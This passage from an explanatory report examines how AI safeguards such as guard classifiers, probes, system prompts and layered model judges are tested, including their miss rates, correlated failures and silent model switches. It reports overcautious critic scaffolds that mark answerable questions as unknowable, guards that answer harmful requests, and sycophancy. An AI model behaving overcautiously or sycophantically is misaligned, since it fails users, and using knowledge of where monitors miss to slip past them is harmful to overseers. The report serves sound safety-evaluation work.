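Qwen3Guard's accuracy dropped because it was much worse at blocking harmful prompts that were new. Young's totals imply that it blocked about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy also fell, from 51.1% to 24.8%, but little of that drop came from blocking a smaller share of harmful prompts. It was about equally bad on both sets, blocking about 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones.

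The same problem affects Young's advice to judge guards mainly by how small their drop is. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it also wrongly flagged about a third of harmless prompts, so a school that chose it would get many complaints from pupils. Those errors hardly lower its score on the new part, since almost all the prompts there are harmful.

Young is careful about the cause of the fall because the study can't separate two explanations. Qwen3Guard may have had the public prompts in its training data, but the new prompts also differed in kind, placing harmful requests in more plausible settings. Young wrote the new prompts and may have favoured attacks that seemed likely to work, and with only 145 of them the margin of error is about plus or minus 8 percentage points. None of this comes close to explaining a fall of more than 50 points, so it seems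 reasonable not to trust a guard's public benchmark score until someone has tested the guard on private examples.

The study doesn't show how much harm the missed prompts would cause in a product. The base model might refuse some of them, as it did the Bengali requests.

### Guards that have to apply the application's own rules

A miss rate also depends on what the tester counts as harmful. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), public benchmarks and guard models follow inconsistent policies, and they differ more on users' prompts than on models' answers. The tutor company also has its own rules, which forbid the tutor from giving a complete solution to tonight's homework, even though that is harmless by any general standard.

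Some guard models accept a written policy along with the conversation, so a company can change the rules without retraining the guard. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested how well this works. Their benchmark has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three policies, and the guard has to list exactly which rules the chatbot broke. The policies come in three levels of difficulty:

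- At the lowest level, a policy has about 16 rules that the guard can check one at a time. About half of them are distractors, which are on the same topic as the conversation but don't apply to it.
- The middle level adds exceptions, which can excuse a broken rule, and conditions, which can make a rule stricter.
- The highest level rewrites the policy with made-up concepts, so that the guard can't rely on what it learned about safety in training.

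GPT-5.5, which had the best average result on the benchmark's broader matching score, listed exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases at the lowest level, 35.3% at the middle level and 12.9% at the highest. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model made for this job, did so in 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2% of cases. When it judged one rule at a time with the relevant exceptions already attached, it reached 42.3% at the middle level, so most of its difficulty there came from combining the rules. A developer could therefore split a long policy into separate checks, though each answer would then need many calls to the guard.

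These scores make the guards look worse than they would in many products. A typical conversation broke five to seven rules, and missing one counted as a complete failure, whereas the tutor's output filter only needs to find one broken rule to block an answer. But some of the mistakes would matter in any product. GPT-5.5 sometimes reacted to a keyword regardless of who was speaking, and flagged the chatbot for a statement it had only reported or denied. A tutor that explains propaganda posters in a history lesson could run into this often.

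SafePyramid is a component test whose conversations all came from one model, Grok-4.1. Zhang and colleagues used other models to write the policies and check the labels, which makes the labels more reliable but doesn't vary the style of the conversations. If guards handle some models' answers better than others', their scores could differ on conversations from the model behind the tutor.

General guards have particular trouble with harms specific to one application. In CompanionSafe, a guard trained on companion conversations that had gone wrong had an average F1 score of 68.3 across harm categories. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an open guard that was given the companion policy in writing, scored about 37.

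### What component tests are good for

A component test is quick enough that the tutor company could run its filter on 5,000 labelled messages every night. An end-to-end test needs far more requests, because harmful answers are rare. In the invented example, A releases 8.8 harmful answers per 10,000 requests and B releases 15.4. If a tester sent 10,000 requests to each, chance alone would hide or reverse the difference about one time in ten. Measuring the filter's miss rate on model B's drafts is also slow, since B would have to answer 100,000 requests to produce 500 harmful drafts. A safer model would have to answer even more.

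Component tests are also easy to repeat and compare. The list of messages stays the same, so if the miss rate rises after an update, the update is probably the reason. The tester can run two filters on the same list and see which messages one caught and the other missed.

A component test can show that a filter is bad before anyone builds a product around it. In Young's study, a community-made version of Llama Guard blocked only 4.5% of harmful prompts, so it would probably add little protection to any model. Two other guards sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them, one of them in 13.6% of its responses. An end-to-end test might not reveal this, because the application might treat the answer as an error and block the message anyway.

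When a filter is tested by itself, a bad result is usually more informative than a good one. A filter that misses nearly everything in a broad set of examples will probably add little protection to any model, while one that catches 95% of them may work very well with model A and poorly with model B.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, leave room for both kinds of test. The institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems, and it wrote the principles for the companies that develop them. It recommends five steps:

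1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom, and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards in the plan, including any that control who gets access and any that keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they are good enough, with third parties either collecting it or reviewing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim.

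The evidence can come from attacks on all the safeguards combined, attacks on individual components, or tests on existing datasets. But the institute's example of a requirement, that safeguards must prevent users from using the model for malicious cyberattacks, concerns what the whole system allows. A filter's miss rate can help show that this requirement is met only when combined with further evidence about the model. In May 2025 the institute added a worked example, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, written as a *safety case*, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

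*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, puts more weight on making results comparable. It recommends that companies report their safeguards' performance on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and false alarm rates on harmless prompts. Separate results would help with the problem in the invented example, because a filter's success on common, easy cases could no longer hide its failures on rarer ones. Shared benchmarks would still need private examples, or companies could end up training their filters on the test.

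### Detectors that cannot be tested without the model

All these component tests assume that the safeguard takes text as input, which a tester can get from anywhere. A detector that reads the base model's activations can't be tested this way. The simplest version, a *linear probe*, multiplies each number in the activations by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. Those activations exist only once a particular model has processed a message, so without the model the probe has no input.

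A tester could save a model's activations and run the probe on them later without running the model again. Repeated tests would then take less compute, but they would still depend on activations from that model.

Their dependence on the model also makes these detectors attractive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate guard model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. The probe needs so few because the base model has already done most of the computation in processing the text. In tests on a fixed set of jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, probes were about as hard to get past as separate classifiers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) likewise treats the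 reuse of a model's internal features as the main reason such detectors are efficient.

Developers can also combine the two designs. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes systems in which a probe checks everything and passes only the uncertain cases to a separate guard model. A component test of that guard model would need to use those cases, which are likely to be harder than average, and finding them requires running the base model.

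A probe may still work after the model changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fitted probes for harmful prompts to four models and applied them, unchanged, to models later trained from those four. A provider still has to run each successor to check whether the probe is accurate, but if it is, the provider doesn't have to fit a new one.

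The tutor company can't do even that, because it has no access to the activations. If the provider has a probe, the tutor company can rely on the provider's test results, or it can send requests to the complete system and count the refusals. When it counts refusals, it can't always tell whether the probe or the model caused them.

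## Does a test result hold after the model is changed?

When the tutor company moves to a newer model in November, it could avoid repeating the whole September test if its unchanged wrapper had as much effect with the new model as with the old one.

### What carry-over means

A wrapper's effect *carries over* if the wrapper changes safety by about the same amount on every model. In statistical terms, there is no interaction between the wrapper and the model. Checking this takes four measurements, with and without the wrapper on each of two models.

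| Share of safe answers (invented figures) | September model | November model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the wrapper | 70% | 80% |
| With the wrapper | 85% | 82% |
| Effect of the wrapper | +15 points | +2 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

**interaction = (82 − 80) − (85 − 70) = −13 points**

The tutor was slightly less safe in November than in September, even though the new model is safer on its own. If the effect had carried over from September, the tutor would have given safe answers 95% of the time. A company that had only its September result and the provider's scores for the two bare models would have expected an improvement.

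Even if the safeguards still added 15 points after the model changed, the September figure of 85% would be out of date. But the company could work out the new figure by testing the new model without the safeguards and adding 15 points.

Whether a wrapper's effect carries over to a new model can depend on whether the tester compares differences or ratios. In September the wrapper raised the share of safe answers by 15 points, which halved the share of unsafe answers from 30% to 15%. In November the tutor would give safe answers 95% of the time if the wrapper added 15 points again, but 90% if it halved the unsafe share again. And if the new model gave safe answers 90% of the time without the wrapper, a 15-point gain would be impossible because the share can't exceed 100%. An effect that helps one model and harms another doesn't carry over by either measure.

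### Six models in the same scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured this interaction on a large scale. The study used the February 2026 versions of six models and four benchmarks:

- BBQ tests for social bias.
- TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions.
- A mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that look similar.
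- A set of opinion questions tests for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

Each model answered every question directly and through three scaffolds. In the *ReAct* scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator. In the *multi-agent* scaffold, the model writes a draft, a second copy of the model criticises it, and the first copy may revise it once. In the *map-reduce* scaffold, the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers them separately and combines the answers.

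Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting the data, but later changed some details, such as adding the sixth model and replacing the planned statistical method with a related one. After exclusions, the study had 60,112 scored answers.

With direct calls, 75.9% of answers were safe by the benchmarks' own definitions. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure in every 14 questions.

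These averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Direct calls | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (three benchmarks) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

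If each scaffold had the same effect on every model, differences this large would occur by chance with a probability below 10⁻⁹⁴. The test compares odds rather than percentage points, so the models' different starting points don't explain the result by themselves.

The sycophancy questions give the clearest case. These are the shares of answers that resisted the user's opinion:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
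|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 49.0% | 11.0% |
| Map-reduce | 32.2% | 29.8% |
| Effect of the scaffold | −16.8 points | +18.8 points |

The interaction is 35.6 points. Averaged over the five models with usable data, map-reduce changed sycophancy by 0.4 points, so the average would not have helped anyone building on Llama 4 or Opus. A company that tested map-reduce on Llama 4 might have adopted it to reduce sycophancy, then made its product more sycophantic by switching to Opus.

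One possible reason is that the model writes the smaller questions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its smaller questions roughly half the time, and Llama 4 did so roughly a quarter of the time. When Opus mentioned them, it resisted the user's opinion in 18.7% of cases, compared with 46.0% when it left them out. Gringras found this pattern only after looking through the results, and it doesn't establish the cause. But it suggests how a new model can change the text that passes through a scaffold even if the developer keeps the scaffold's code the same.

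### How much the scaffold mattered

Scaffold type explained only 0.5% of the variance in the results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Scaffolds can still matter, because the 0.5% describes a scaffold's average effect across models and benchmarks, and effects in opposite directions cancel out. A small share of variance can also be a sizeable effect when each answer is either safe or unsafe. Differences among the four overall safety rates, including the 7.3-point drop, account for only about 0.4% of the variance in such answers. The benchmark's share is large mainly because some benchmarks are much harder than others. With direct calls, models passed about 91% of the BBQ questions and 34% of the sycophancy questions.

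More seriously, map-reduce damaged the test itself. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the calls that handled the smaller questions almost never included the answer options. Part of the 7.3-point loss therefore came from models working on incomplete questions rather than from any change in how safely they behave.

To estimate how much, Gringras reran 200 of the BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models, with the answer options added to every call. This repair recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. The five models had lost between 7.5 and 30.5 points on these questions before the repair, and between 1.5 and 10.5 after it. The differences between models became much smaller but didn't disappear. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 200 questions. Gringras didn't run the repair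 on the sycophancy questions, which had the largest interaction.

The bare model's score also depends on the form of the test. When Gringras gave models 70 of the sycophancy questions without answer options, Opus's score rose by 32.9 points and GPT-5.2's by 2.9, and Opus replaced GPT-5.2 as the top scorer. Some of the change may come from the scoring, because the open answers were scored by a different method. Either way, the tutor company can't safely estimate the score of a product in which children type freely by adding the wrapper's effect to a provider's multiple-choice score.

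Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is too wide to show whether a combined score is worthless or very good, which is a good reason not to approve a product on the basis of a combined score above some threshold.

Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study, and this might have favoured that model. With Opus excluded, the differences between the remaining models were smaller but still far too large to be due to chance.

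### From scaffolds to safeguards

Gringras tested scaffolds, and most scaffolds aren't safeguards. The results refute the general assumption that whatever surrounds a model has the same effect on every model. They don't show how much the effect of a content filter depends on the model, and a filter can block a message regardless of how the model would have responded to it.

The multi-agent scaffold is the closest to a safeguard, since its critic is told to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false answers. On these benchmarks, it improved Llama 4's overall score by 3.8 points but lowered GPT-5.2's and Mistral's by 3.9 points each.

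Much of the harm came from overcaution. On BBQ questions with a passage that gives the answer, the critic lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. On questions where the passage doesn't settle the answer and "unknown" is correct, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. A tutor with this critic might tell a child that the answer to a question can't be known when it is in her textbook.

Gringras also gave all six models the same review instructions at different strengths, on 300 questions from BBQ and 300 from TruthfulQA. The weak and strong reviews used the same number of calls, so only the instructions differed. On each benchmark, the strongest review changed accuracy in the same direction for all six models, but by different amounts. Compared with a direct answer, the strongest review for bias lowered BBQ accuracy by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). The strongest review for misconceptions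 raised TruthfulQA accuracy by between 0.4 points (Opus) and 18.7 points (Llama 4). Opus had little room to improve on TruthfulQA, where it already scored 98.3%, but its BBQ accuracy could have fallen much further than it did.

### The same system prompts on thirteen models

A system prompt is the part of a wrapper most likely to interact with the model, because the model has to follow it. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same system prompts and the same safe and unsafe requests. The eight types of prompt included ones that told the model to answer directly, refuse harmful requests or ask for clarification. Each type had a vague version, an explicit version and a version that also included instructions for when the model was in doubt.

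A prompt could make a model refuse more unsafe requests in two ways. The model could get better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or it could simply refuse more of everything. To separate these, Gupta and Tanwisuth used two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for studying how people pick out faint signals. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, *F* is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

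**discriminability: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)**

**criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]**

A higher *d′* means the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower *c* means it refuses more readily.

All 13 models refused more readily with the "refuse" prompts than with the "answer" prompts, and the average criterion fell from 0.553 to 0.302. For a model with a discriminability (*d′*) of 2.4, which is close to the average, that drop would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more readily but didn't reliably improve *d′*. The type of prompt had a small effect on *d′*, raising it for some models and lowering it for others. The choice of model had a much larger effect, with an effect size of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 for the type of prompt.

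If this holds for the tutor, a stricter system prompt should make the company's November model more cautious, as it did the September model. But the company can't expect the prompt to preserve the old model's ability to tell a pupil's question about bleach from a request for instructions. It also can't assume that the prompt will make both models more cautious by the same amount, because Gupta and Tanwisuth's statistical analysis estimated average effects and didn't test whether each prompt's effect was the same across models.

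The evidence is weaker for the newest models. Ten open-weight models answered 850 requests under each prompt, but three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30. A small language model classified the answers, and a human rater who checked a sample from the frontier models agreed with only 69% of the final labels. The prompts were also simpler than those in real products, which usually combine several aims.

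### When the provider changes the model

So far the tutor company has chosen when to change models, but a provider that hosts the model can force the change. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to a retired model fail. It announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and retired the model on 30 November. If the tutor had used Sonnet 4.5, the tutor company would have had two months in the middle of a school term to choose and test a replacement.

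A new model may not even support the settings used in the original test. Many testers set a model's *temperature*, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero so that results are easier to repeat. Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and its newer models had already stopped accepting any value except the default.

A model's retirement is hard to miss because the product stops working. A change is easier to miss when the developer requests the model by a name that the provider can switch to a new version. Google offers "stable" names for models that "usually don't change" and "latest" names that move to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the name "chat-latest" moved to a new version on 24 November 2026. OpenAI plans to keep updating the model behind that name and recommends other models for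 finished products. Choosing a name that stays with one version is called *pinning*, and it removes this risk until that version is retired.

The model name in a request does not always identify which model answers. When Gringras requested "deepseek-chat" in February 2026, the name referred to DeepSeek V3.2. When Yang (2026) later requested the same name 1,638 times for *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, every answer came from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Gringras also had to discard all 2,000 answers to the sycophancy questions attributed to Gemini 3 Pro, because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them.

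### Fifty batches from another model

Yang studied whether several checks on an AI agent miss the same dangerous actions, using language models to judge whether each proposed action, such as deleting a database, should go ahead. Yang sent 1,119 actions to Claude Opus 5 in 112 batches, through a coding assistant, and recorded which model answered each call. Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 50 of the batches instead.

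In 12 of these the change followed a refusal, and in two more the transcript showed a change of version. In the other 36, only the field that names the model showed the change. Yang had expected changes to be rare and planned to base the main analysis on whichever version answered most batches. That would have left only 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so Yang dropped the plan.

The changes also varied by collection. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in a collection about cloud accounts, databases and similar systems, but only 32% in another. If a provider reroutes requests on some topics more often than others, a tester may get the least evidence about the requested model on the topics that matter most for safety.

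Yang doesn't name a cause, but one possible cause is the automatic switching that Anthropic describes in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. In Anthropic's own apps and its coding assistant, Claude Code, classifiers screen for risky cybersecurity requests and by default pass them from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8. That would fit the uneven pattern. Anthropic says users see a notice when this happens, which fits less well with the 36 silent batches. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a similar difficulty with another model, where Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer's text.

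If the tutor company turns on switching for its own API requests, it can let Anthropic choose the replacement or name up to three models itself. Naming them is safer for this purpose because the company can test each one first. After a switch, Anthropic may send later requests in the conversation straight to the replacement for about an hour. Those answers carry no marker of the switch, so the company should record the model's name with every answer, not only when the model refuses.

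Recording model names doesn't catch every change. The programmer Simon Willison describes how Anthropic at first made Fable 5 less effective on some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. A log of model names would probably not have revealed this. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and began sending those requests visibly to Opus 4.8.

### A newer model can be a worse safeguard

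Yang's judges also show what can happen when a company updates the model behind a safeguard. These are the results for judges that ran on Claude Sonnet, counting a referral to a human as a catch:

| Model behind the judge | Harmful actions missed (of 560) | Harmless actions flagged (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, first run | 38 | 6 |
| Sonnet 4.6, later run | 21 | 76 |
| Sonnet 5 | 95 | 4 |

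Sonnet 5 missed at least two and a half times as many harmful actions as Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 4.6 itself raised nearly 13 times as many false alarms in its second run as in its first. Between those runs, Yang had changed the instructions, the number of actions in each batch and the way the judge received them. Some of Sonnet 5's extra misses may therefore come from the test conditions rather than the model. For the tutor company, this means pinning a guard's version doesn't keep its test results valid if the application changes how it sends text to the guard.

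### Which changes call for which tests

Gringras recommends treating the model, prompt and scaffold together as the thing to test. That doesn't mean every change has to start the testing again from nothing. The tutor's input filter gives the same verdict on a child's message whichever model would have answered it, so its component test survives a change of base model. Other results don't:

| What changes | What to test again | What can stay |
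|---|---|---|
| Base model, including any fallback model | The complete tutor, and the output filter's miss rate on the new model's drafts | Component test of the input filter |
| System prompt | The complete tutor, with harmless questions as well as harmful ones | Component test of the input filter |
| Guard model, its threshold or its policy | The guard on the old list of messages and on recent drafts, then a smaller test of the complete tutor | Tests of the bare model |
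| Scaffold or retrieved text | The complete tutor, and whether the full question and the safety instructions reach every call | Component tests, if the filters still receive text in the same form |
| Model settings | The complete tutor | Component test of the input filter |
| The model or instructions that score the test | The scores of saved answers from the previous test | The saved answers themselves |

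A change in scoring can look like a change in the product. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) scored models with the same judge but 12 versions of its instructions. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the wording. If the tutor company changed its scoring instructions in the same week as its base model, it couldn't tell which change had affected the result.

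The best time to compare two base models is before the old one is retired, while the company can still send the same questions to both. Detecting a smaller change takes more questions. Gringras calculates that 500 questions per version give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% safe answers to about 84%. By the same method, detecting a fall to 89% would take about 15,000 per version. If a product lets its owner choose the model, as one AI toy did, the company needs to make this comparison for every model on offer.

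Testers also have to decide whether to include fallback models, which answer when the main model refuses. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, has an explicit setting for this. A tester can leave fallback models out and record the refusals, or include them and test the product as users would experience it. The tutor company needs to include them if its product uses a fallback.

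If a provider changes something without announcing it, the company won't know to retest. The company can guard against this by sending the same few hundred requests to the complete tutor every week and comparing the answers with the previous week's. This would catch a large change within days, but it would usually miss a fall of one point.

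## Do the layers fail on the same cases?

A harmful request to the homework tutor has to get past an input filter, the base model's refusal training and an output filter. If these safeguards failed on different requests, the tutor company could make a good argument to a school that the product is very safe, even though each safeguard has flaws. Failing on different requests is the third meaning of "independently".

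### The multiplication argument

Engineers call safeguards that back each other up *layers*. Suppose the input filter misses 10% of harmful messages, and the model would answer 10% of harmful messages if there were no filter. If these failures are independent, the model answers a tenth of the messages that the filter misses, so 1% of harmful messages get an answer. A third independent layer with the same failure rate would reduce this to 0.1%.

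Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend the argument to ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten techniques would fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

Real safeguards are usually somewhere in between. Two safeguards have *correlated failures* if they miss the same cases more often than chance would predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that receive the same inputs:

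**joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))**

The joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that both layers miss. The two layers have miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and φ is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if they overlap more than chance would predict, and negative if they overlap less. The multiplication argument uses only *p*₁*p*₂. The rest of the formula corrects for the overlap, and the square root scales φ so that 1 means the layers miss exactly the same cases.

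For two layers that each miss 10%, the square root comes to 0.09:

| φ | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which many people would call weak, nearly doubles the joint miss rate.

φ is harder to interpret when one layer is much better than the other, because it can't reach 1 unless the miss rates are equal. If one layer misses 1% of cases and the other misses 20%, the highest possible φ is about 0.2. At that value, the weaker layer misses everything that the better layer misses, so it adds no protection at all.

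### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Software engineers argued about this question in the 1980s. Some wanted to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once, and using the majority's answer. The method assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random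 tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer on 99% of the tests. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would be expected to fail on the same test about 126 times if the failures were independent. This happened 1,255 times. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but they can disagree in borderline cases because a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer also forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined also occurred in programs from different universities, so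 having the same teachers doesn't explain them.

Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other programs, and they don't conclude that using several versions is useless. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out that groups of three versions from this experiment, deciding by majority vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so an engineer who had built only one group could not have assumed it was as good as the average.

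Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already proved that separate work isn't enough for independent failures. Suppose θ(*x*) is the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input *x*. If two teams work separately, the probability that both programs fail on that input is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

**joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ**

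The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. So when some inputs are harder than others, two programs fail together more often than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates, even if the teams never communicate.

The same reasoning applies to filters. Suppose two companies separately build filters for the tutor, and each filter has a 5% chance of missing an easy message and a 55% chance of missing a hard one. If a tenth of harmful messages are hard, each filter misses 10% overall. About 0.25% of the easy messages and 30% of the hard ones get past both filters, which is 3.25% of all harmful messages. Multiplying the two 10% miss rates would give only 1%. A message that one filter has missed is probably hard, so the other filter is more likely to miss it too.

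In that example, the same messages are hard for both filters. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that cases that are hard for one method may be easy for the other. The *covariance* then replaces the variance. It is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods and negative if different cases do.

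Suppose a tenth of messages are also hard for the second filter, but none of these are hard for the first. Each filter still misses 10% of harmful messages, but only 0.75% get past both, compared with 1% if the filters failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues warn that nobody could currently justify assuming such a negative correlation in a real application. Still, the theory gives the tutor company a reason to prefer layers that work in different ways to several layers of one kind.

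### Rules and model judges on the same actions

Yang tested whether this works for checks on an AI agent's proposed actions. The *rule layer* compares the text of an action with 174 fixed patterns. The four *judges* are language models that read the action and decide whether to allow it, warn about it, block it or refer it to a human.

Of the 1,119 labelled actions, 560 were harmful ones that a check should block. These are the results for two pairs of layers, with a referral to a human counted as a catch:

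| Pair | Miss rates alone | Predicted joint miss rate | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku judge and Opus judge | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Multiplying the separate miss rates gives nearly the right joint miss rate for the rule layer and a judge. For the two judges, it underestimates the joint miss rate almost fivefold, and the correlation between their misses (φ) is about 0.43. Both judges are Claude models, and the Opus verdicts include the 50 batches that an older version answered.

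Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of *equivalent layers*. This is the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate, if each of them missed as much as a typical layer in the pair:

**equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(typical miss rate)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the typical miss rate is the geometric mean, which for two layers is √(*p*₁*p*₂). Both Claude judges miss 10.5%, so their typical miss rate is also 10.5%:

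**ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105) = (−2.96) ÷ (−2.25) ≈ 1.3**

The second judge therefore adds the equivalent of about a third of an independent layer. The rule layer and the Opus judge together are equivalent to about 2.1 independent layers. Across all pairs, two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, and the rule layer with a judge was equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.1.

The measure can mislead when the miss rates are very unequal. Yang also tested a simple list of 50 blocked patterns, which missed 85.7% of harmful actions. Paired with a judge, the list scored above 1.9, which looks like near-perfect independence. But the pair would have scored at least 1.83 even if the list had missed every action that the judge missed. A score near 2 is strong evidence of independence only if complete overlap would have given a score near 1.

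Yang doesn't claim to have shown that the rule layer and the judges fail independently. Only seven cases got past both the rule layer and the Opus judge, so their true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. None of the rule-and-judge pairs passed the stricter statistical test for independence that Yang had chosen in advance. Independence is even harder to establish when failures are rarer. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming it at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

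The results were also less encouraging on another team's collection of dangerous commands, most of which every layer missed. The misses of the rule-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Much of that overlap arose because some commands were hard for every layer, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts.

Yang estimates that hard cases also explain between 32% and 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on the measure of difficulty and whether referrals count as misses. The rest might come from something the judges have in common, such as similar training, or from differences in difficulty that the measure didn't capture.

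### What a new layer adds

A company adding a layer might choose the one with the lowest miss rate. Yang tested this by adding different layers to each of the four possible groups of three judges, drawn from four judges in total. For each group, Yang counted the harmful actions that all three judges missed and the new layer caught. The table shows the sum of the four counts, so the same action can be counted more than once. Referrals to a human count as misses, because one judge referred far more actions than the others and would otherwise get credit for leaving the decision to someone else.

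| New layer | Miss rate alone | Extra catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge (average) | 13.3% | 22 |
| List of 50 blocked patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the fourth judge had almost the same miss rate, but the rule layer added about four times as many catches. The groups of judges had each missed between 19 and 32 harmful actions, and the rule layer caught nearly nine in ten of these. If referrals count as catches, the rule layer's lead shrinks to 31 extra catches against 21.

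The extra cloud rules lowered the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the rules and judges together caught no more actions than before. Nearly all the actions the extra rules caught had already been caught by all four judges. The crude list of 50 patterns was very inaccurate, but it still caught a few actions that three judges had missed.

The reason is that a new layer can only help with cases that get past the existing ones:

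**reduction in joint misses = share that the existing layers miss × share of those that the new layer catches**

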